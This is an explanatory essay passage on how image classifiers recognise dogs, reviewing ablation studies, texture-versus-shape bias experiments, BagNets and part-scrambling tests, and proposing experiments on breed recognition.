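Networks often have several units that do similar work. Suppose two units both detect dog heads and the next layer needs only one of them. Removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that dog heads don't matter, when removing both units would show that they do. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this kind of redundancy, along with units that mattered to most classes, units that mattered to a few and units that didn't matter at all.

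Removing units in groups avoids the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues built a group for each class by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal caused the largest further drop in accuracy. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. For dogs, the natural test would be to remove all the head units and report accuracy for each breed.

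Even a perfect ablation shows only whether a trained network uses a unit, and the network might have performed as well if it had never learned that unit. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, discouraged selectivity during training instead of removing selective units afterwards. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that, in a follow-up, networks whose units were less selective coped better with natural kinds of image damage. This suggests that selective units aren't the only way to build a good classifier, and perhaps not the best, but it doesn't change what the bed unit does in a network that has one.

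The training method also affects how much damage removing a single unit does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that batch normalisation reduced the largest accuracy loss in any one class. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, reduced it much further when they applied it to the last convolutional layer. The network has to work with half of that layer missing, so it can't rely on a single unit to detect beds. In networks trained this way, a dog-head unit could look unimportant only because other units carry the same information.

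In vision transformers, most features are spread over many units, so it makes more sense to remove combinations of units. Kim and colleagues removed small sets of features, but their overall percentages don't show whether the animal-forehead feature matters for recognising dogs. To find out, one would suppress that feature alone and compare the loss for each breed with the loss from suppressing an equally active feature unrelated to heads.

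## Whether texture and local patches are enough

If fur or a few small patches are enough to distinguish a dog's breed, a network could identify the breed without combining parts into a whole dog. Such a network might still have units for heads and snouts, but the arrangement of those parts would have little effect on the label. Several experiments in the late 2010s suggested that ImageNet networks work roughly this way.

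### A cat in elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks label objects by shape or by texture. They used cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one thing and the texture of another.

The images combine pictures from two sets, which cover 16 everyday categories, including dogs, cats, elephants, cars and clocks. One set has 160 objects on white backgrounds, and the other has 48 textures. The texture for an animal is usually a patch of skin or fur that fills the frame, and the texture for a bottle is many bottles together. Geirhos and colleagues used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so each network could recognise the object and the texture separately.

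A technique called style transfer merges an object with a texture. It adjusts the pixels of an image x to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (F(x) − F(object))² + β · Σ (G(x) − G(texture))²

F lists a network's activations position by position, so the first term preserves the layout of the object. G, the table of paired activations from *Feature Visualization*, records which patterns occur together but not where they are. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

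Five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations gave 1,280. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 with a real conflict. The score is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of images labelled by their shape and N_texture the number labelled by their texture. Answers that match neither don't count. If a network labels 15 images out of 100 by shape, 45 by texture and 40 as something else, its shape bias is 15/60, or 25%.

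| Who or what labelled the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

In one example, ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%. Its next two most probable classes were a lemur and a black swan.

The test included InceptionV1's architecture, so the result bears directly on the claim that this network builds dogs from parts. But the test pools all breeds into one category, "dog". It shows how networks classify a dog shape covered in clock faces or elephant skin, whereas telling breeds apart requires distinguishing between kinds of fur and between dog-like shapes. A test of breed recognition would put a beagle's coat on a husky's shape.

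The strength of the texture bias also depends on how the images are made. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. They consider these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them.

### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge's BagNets go further than the cue-conflict test, because these networks can't use the overall shape of an object at all. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 in which no unit can see more than a small square of the photograph. It computes features for each square separately and averages the evidence:

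score for class c = b + average over patches p of (w · f(p))

Here f(p) holds the features of one patch, w holds the class's weights and b is a constant. Suppose four patches of a beagle photograph show an ear, a nose, some fur and the lawn, and contribute 3, 2, 1 and 0 to "beagle". Their contributions total 6 wherever the patches are in the picture, so the ear would still contribute 3 if it were on the dog's back.

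Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested some networks on ordinary ImageNet and others on a stylised version, in which style transfer replaces the texture of every photograph with that of a random painting. They report how often the correct class was among the five classes a network scored highest.

| Largest patch the network can use | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
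| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

So by this measure, patches a seventh as wide as the photograph are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs correctly, without information about how the patches are arranged. The collapse on stylised images confirms that small patches are much less useful without the original texture.

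These top-five figures could, however, hide considerable confusion between dog breeds. If fur narrowed a photograph down to twelve similar breeds, five of them picked at random would include the right one 42% of the time. Even with the largest patches, the error rate is 13.6%, nearly double ResNet-50's 7.1%, so ResNet-50 gains some accuracy from seeing more of the image at once.

BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet by adding up evidence from individual patches, but an unrestricted network trained on the same photographs may or may not work this way. In many photographs, a 33-pixel patch is also large enough to contain a dog's eye or nose, so a BagNet could have good eye and nose detectors and add up their outputs.

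### Moving the pieces

Rearranging an object tests more directly whether an ordinary network needs its parts in the right places. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) scrambled the pieces of objects and showed the results to VGG-19. The network still classified them very well. People mostly failed to recognise them, and one person described a scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar.

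They also did the reverse, keeping the overall shape and changing the fine detail of the outline. People recognised these objects almost perfectly, but VGG-19's top five guesses never included a correct label. The network therefore depended heavily on small stretches of outline. Because outline isn't texture, this is evidence against the idea that texture alone decides the label.

In 2022, Baker and Elder ran a similar test on silhouettes of animals. They mirrored one half of each animal and rejoined it to the other half, which disrupted the overall configuration but largely preserved the local features of the outline. People recognised the altered animals less well than the intact ones, but the networks recognised both about equally well.

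These results can be reconciled with the argument that InceptionV1 detects how dog parts are arranged as well as whether they are present, because the label and the head unit can respond differently to the same image. A scrambled head might stop the head unit from firing while separate units for ears, snouts and fur still keep "beagle" as the top label, just as a label can stay the same after a unit is removed. A test that records only the label would then make the network seem insensitive to arrangement, even though one of its units depends on it completely.

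Finding part detectors in a network, however good they are, can't show whether it assembles the parts into a whole dog. A network can detect ears and snouts reliably and still use them as separate pieces of evidence.

### The husky, the wolf and the snow

Some cues don't involve the animal at all. In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using photographs in which every wolf was on snow and no husky was, and it relied on the snow in the background. They made the classifier faulty on purpose, to test whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its decisions.

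This example is good evidence that a classifier can use the background when the background alone separates the classes, but it is weak evidence about ImageNet networks, because nobody selected their training photographs that way. Snow might help such a network distinguish sled dogs from greyhounds, but it can't help the network distinguish a Siberian husky from a malamute. The cue-conflict test doesn't measure the use of background cues, because its objects come from pictures with white backgrounds.

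### Training can change the preference

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that texture bias isn't built into the architecture. Training on stylised ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, because texture no longer helped with the training task. The bias doesn't depend on ImageNet's many dogs either, since a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had much the same texture bias as one trained on ImageNet.

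In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that texture bias arose mainly from the training objective and from augmentation (random changes to the training photographs). Augmentations such as blurring increased shape bias more than changes to the architecture did. This account of their findings comes from a summary in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025).

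Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, cite the same work for another point, that a network's intermediate layers can contain shape information that doesn't determine its final label. When a network labels the cat in elephant skin an elephant, its cat-ear units may still be active but influence the label less than other units do. Cue-conflict labels therefore can't show that a network lacks dog-head units. Testing this would require recording the head units' activations on the conflict images.

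### Problems with the conflict images

Following texture when it conflicts with shape is also different from needing texture in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues make this distinction and raise several objections to the original experiment. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture fills more of the picture than shape does. It also often transfers colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. People in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. The icons probably explain only a little of the gap between people and classifiers, because people still mostly followed shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to name the texture.

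In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to name both the shape and the texture in the images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. A person who answers with the shape may therefore be unable to make out the texture, rather than ignoring it.

The shape bias score doesn't measure how often a network is right. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right, although the first hardly recognises anything. The score also depends on the labels a network can choose from. If its three best guesses for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, and the test leaves out "rabbit", the network gets credit for recognising a cat.

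In Kim and colleagues' averages for ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, texture's lead over shape shrinks considerably when the list of labels is shorter. With all 1,000 labels available, the networks got 4% of shapes and 21% of textures right, which corresponds to a shape bias of about 16%. With the restricted labels, they got 20% of shapes and 30% of textures right, a shape bias of about 40%.

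Kim and colleagues therefore made a new set of images, with outlines for ten classes that people recognise by shape and shuffled patches for ten recognised by texture. For each kind of image, they scored a network by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all 1,000. A correct label in second place earns 0.5, for example. They measured texture preference as the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

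A value near 0.5 partly reflects the choice of classes, so it isn't clear evidence that the network balances shape and texture evenly. Hourglasses have a distinctive outline and strawberries have a distinctive surface, so the test shows that the network can use either cue when that cue is especially informative. Most dog breeds differ from one another in both shape and coat, and the new score doesn't predict which would matter more for telling them apart.

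### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether. They took ordinary photographs, removed as much as they could of one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
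- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations such as fur but mostly leaves strong edges alone.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people also did the test. Each saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written category names instead of icons. The results are percentages of the accuracy on unaltered photographs:

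| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
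| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept four fifths of its accuracy when most of the texture was removed, but just over a quarter when the tiles were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced this reliance in the same architecture, and CLIP came close to the human figures. EfficientNet is an exception, as it lost three quarters of its accuracy despite an elaborate training recipe.

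The tile sizes help to explain what "local shape" means for a dog. Tiles in the 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, close to the 70 pixels that Zhou and colleagues measured for late units in AlexNet. Tiles in the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. If an eye is 12 pixels wide and a snout 30, and both can be anywhere relative to the grid, the chance that a cut misses them is

(1 − part width / tile width)²

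Large tiles leave the eye intact 70% of the time and the snout 36% of the time. With small tiles, the figures are 46% and 4%. The coarse shuffle therefore moves many parts without damaging them, while the fine shuffle cuts up nearly every snout. The steep fall between the two conditions would be expected if the network needs recognisable snouts but depends less on their position.

However, a high score on the coarse shuffle doesn't prove that a classifier ignores arrangement. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy on the same images, although they notice when a dog is in nine pieces. One tile containing most of a face may be enough to answer "dog". Arrangement might matter more for naming the breed, which this experiment didn't test.

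Shuffling also adds straight lines where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines from shuffled photographs onto intact ones. With a 4 × 4 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training scored 80.9% with the lines alone and 54.8% with shuffled tiles. With an 8 × 8 grid, it scored 54.0% and 6.9%. The lines therefore lower accuracy considerably by themselves, though much less than shuffling does. Because of this effect, the 27.6% for the 6 × 6 grid probably exaggerates how much the network relies on local shape.

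Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network kept 24% of its accuracy on average when they disrupted local shape and 62% when they suppressed texture. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The network relied unusually heavily on texture for some classes, including the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a breed with a wavy coat.

The 38% drop from suppressing texture is nearly twice the drop of about 20% on the 16 broad categories. Texture may be more useful for separating similar classes, such as breeds, than for telling a dog from a car. The comparison is rough because a ResNet-50 had already classified most of the photographs for the 16 categories with high confidence.

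### Whether the two cues were equally suppressed

If shuffling an image to disrupt shape lowers accuracy more than smoothing it to disrupt texture, the network may rely more on shape, or shuffling may only destroy more of the useful information. Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating how much harder each alteration makes it to tell the categories apart.

They first described every photograph with hand-designed measurements of the detail at different scales and in different regions. From the unaltered photographs, they worked out the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories. They then calculated

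J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

for each set of photographs, and from that an index of damage:

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(unaltered)

If J is 2.0 for the unaltered photographs and 1.2 for blurred ones, the index is 0.4. A shape distortion that also reduces J to 1.2 counts as equally damaging, so any difference in a network's accuracy between the blurred and distorted photographs should reflect which cue it relies on.

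Jiang and colleagues chose photographs by Burgert and colleagues' procedure but altered them differently. They suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur, which softens everything, and disrupted shape by stretching and bending the photographs like a rubber sheet instead of cutting them up. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

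The two studies differ in more than calibration. A Gaussian blur removes fine shapes as well as texture. Burgert and colleagues found that their Gaussian blur left 0.66 of the edge structure, on a scale where the unaltered photograph scores 1, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter. A blur strong enough to erase fur will also soften the rim of an eye and probably erase whiskers, while a bent photograph of a dog may still contain recognisable eyes and a nose. Some of what Jiang and colleagues count as reliance on texture could therefore be reliance on small parts.

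The index also depends on the measurements behind it. If those measurements carry little information about eyes and snouts, blur can erase those parts without raising the index much, and would then seem unusually harmful for its measured damage. Jiang and colleagues found similar trends with other measures of separability, but accept that their conclusions depend on the alterations, networks and reference features they chose.

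As of July 2026, no ranking of shape and texture holds across all the methods. Older networks usually classify by texture when style transfer makes it conflict with the shape of a whole object. They also lose accuracy when an alteration destroys fine detail, whether researchers call that detail texture or local shape. Newer training methods and vision transformers generally reduce the losses from both kinds of alteration.

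### A test on dog breeds

Most of this evidence concerns broad categories, but Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) report results for breeds in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*. They used 2,400 photographs from Stanford Dogs and a pretrained network, ResNeXt-50, and trained only its final layer to name the breeds. They compared it with two versions meant to favour shape. In one, which earlier researchers had trained, each filter reads points spread over a wider area. In the other, Sawada and colleagues spread out the points in the pooling steps and left the filters unchanged.

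| Network | Dog breeds | Sketches | Photographs of textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.5% | 54.5% | 46.6% |
| Filters spread out | 45.0% | 57.6% | 46.8% |
| Pooling spread out | 58.7% | 53.6% | 42.9% |

Spreading out the filters improved the results on sketches slightly but lowered them by 26.5 points on dogs. Sawada and colleagues describe the dog photographs as rich in texture and conclude that a strong shape bias is counterproductive for them. They support this with a smoothing test, which changed the dog photographs more than any of their five other collections.

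A loss of fine local detail would explain the fall in accuracy on dogs better than a loss of texture. If texture were the cause, accuracy on photographs of textures should have fallen at least as much. Spreading out the filters left it almost unchanged, and spreading out the pooling steps lowered it by only 3.7 points, compared with 12.8 for dogs. The shape of a muzzle or the set of the eyes can distinguish two breeds with similar coats, and a network that samples more widely spaced points may miss such details. The results are good evidence that breed recognition depends on small features, but they don't show that those features are in the fur.

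### Eyes and snouts as local shapes

An eye is a dark disc with a rim, and a snout is a short block with a nose at the end. Both are local shapes under Burgert and colleagues' definition, which includes the contours of individual parts, and both can fit into a patch that a BagNet might use. A network that relies on local shape may therefore rely on the same parts that Olah and colleagues describe, so "simple local cues" and "part detectors" can refer to the same units.

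Whiskers can be hard to distinguish from texture. A single whisker is a contour, but many close together form a repetitive pattern of fine lines. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and note that many bottles side by side count as a texture. By that definition, a picture full of dogs' eyes would also be a texture.

The views make different predictions once they are stated more precisely. A network might require a correctly arranged head, add up separate parts wherever they are, or use little more than the coat. These possibilities predict different breed labels for three altered photographs:

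| Change to a photograph of a dog | Needs an arranged head | Adds up parts | Uses the coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the intact eyes, ears and snout to the wrong places | Label often changes | Label mostly survives | Label mostly survives |
| Cover the eyes, ears and snout with the dog's own fur | Label often changes | Label often changes | Label mostly survives |
| Keep the parts and give the dog another breed's coat | Label mostly survives | Label mostly survives | Label follows the new coat |

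The scrambling experiments come closest to the first change. Their results favour the view that classifiers add up parts or use texture, although they mostly concern broad categories. Zeiler and Fergus's test on the Pomeranian resembles the second change, and is evidence against the classifier relying on the coat alone, at least for that photograph. The cue-conflict images resemble the third, but they have the surface of an unrelated object in place of the fur, and that surface also covers the background.

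All three changes should leave a natural-looking edge around anything moved, so that the network doesn't respond to cut marks. The first change would also be more informative if researchers recorded the activation of InceptionV1's head unit along with the label. If the activation fell sharply but the label stayed the same, the unit would depend on the arrangement but the classification would not.
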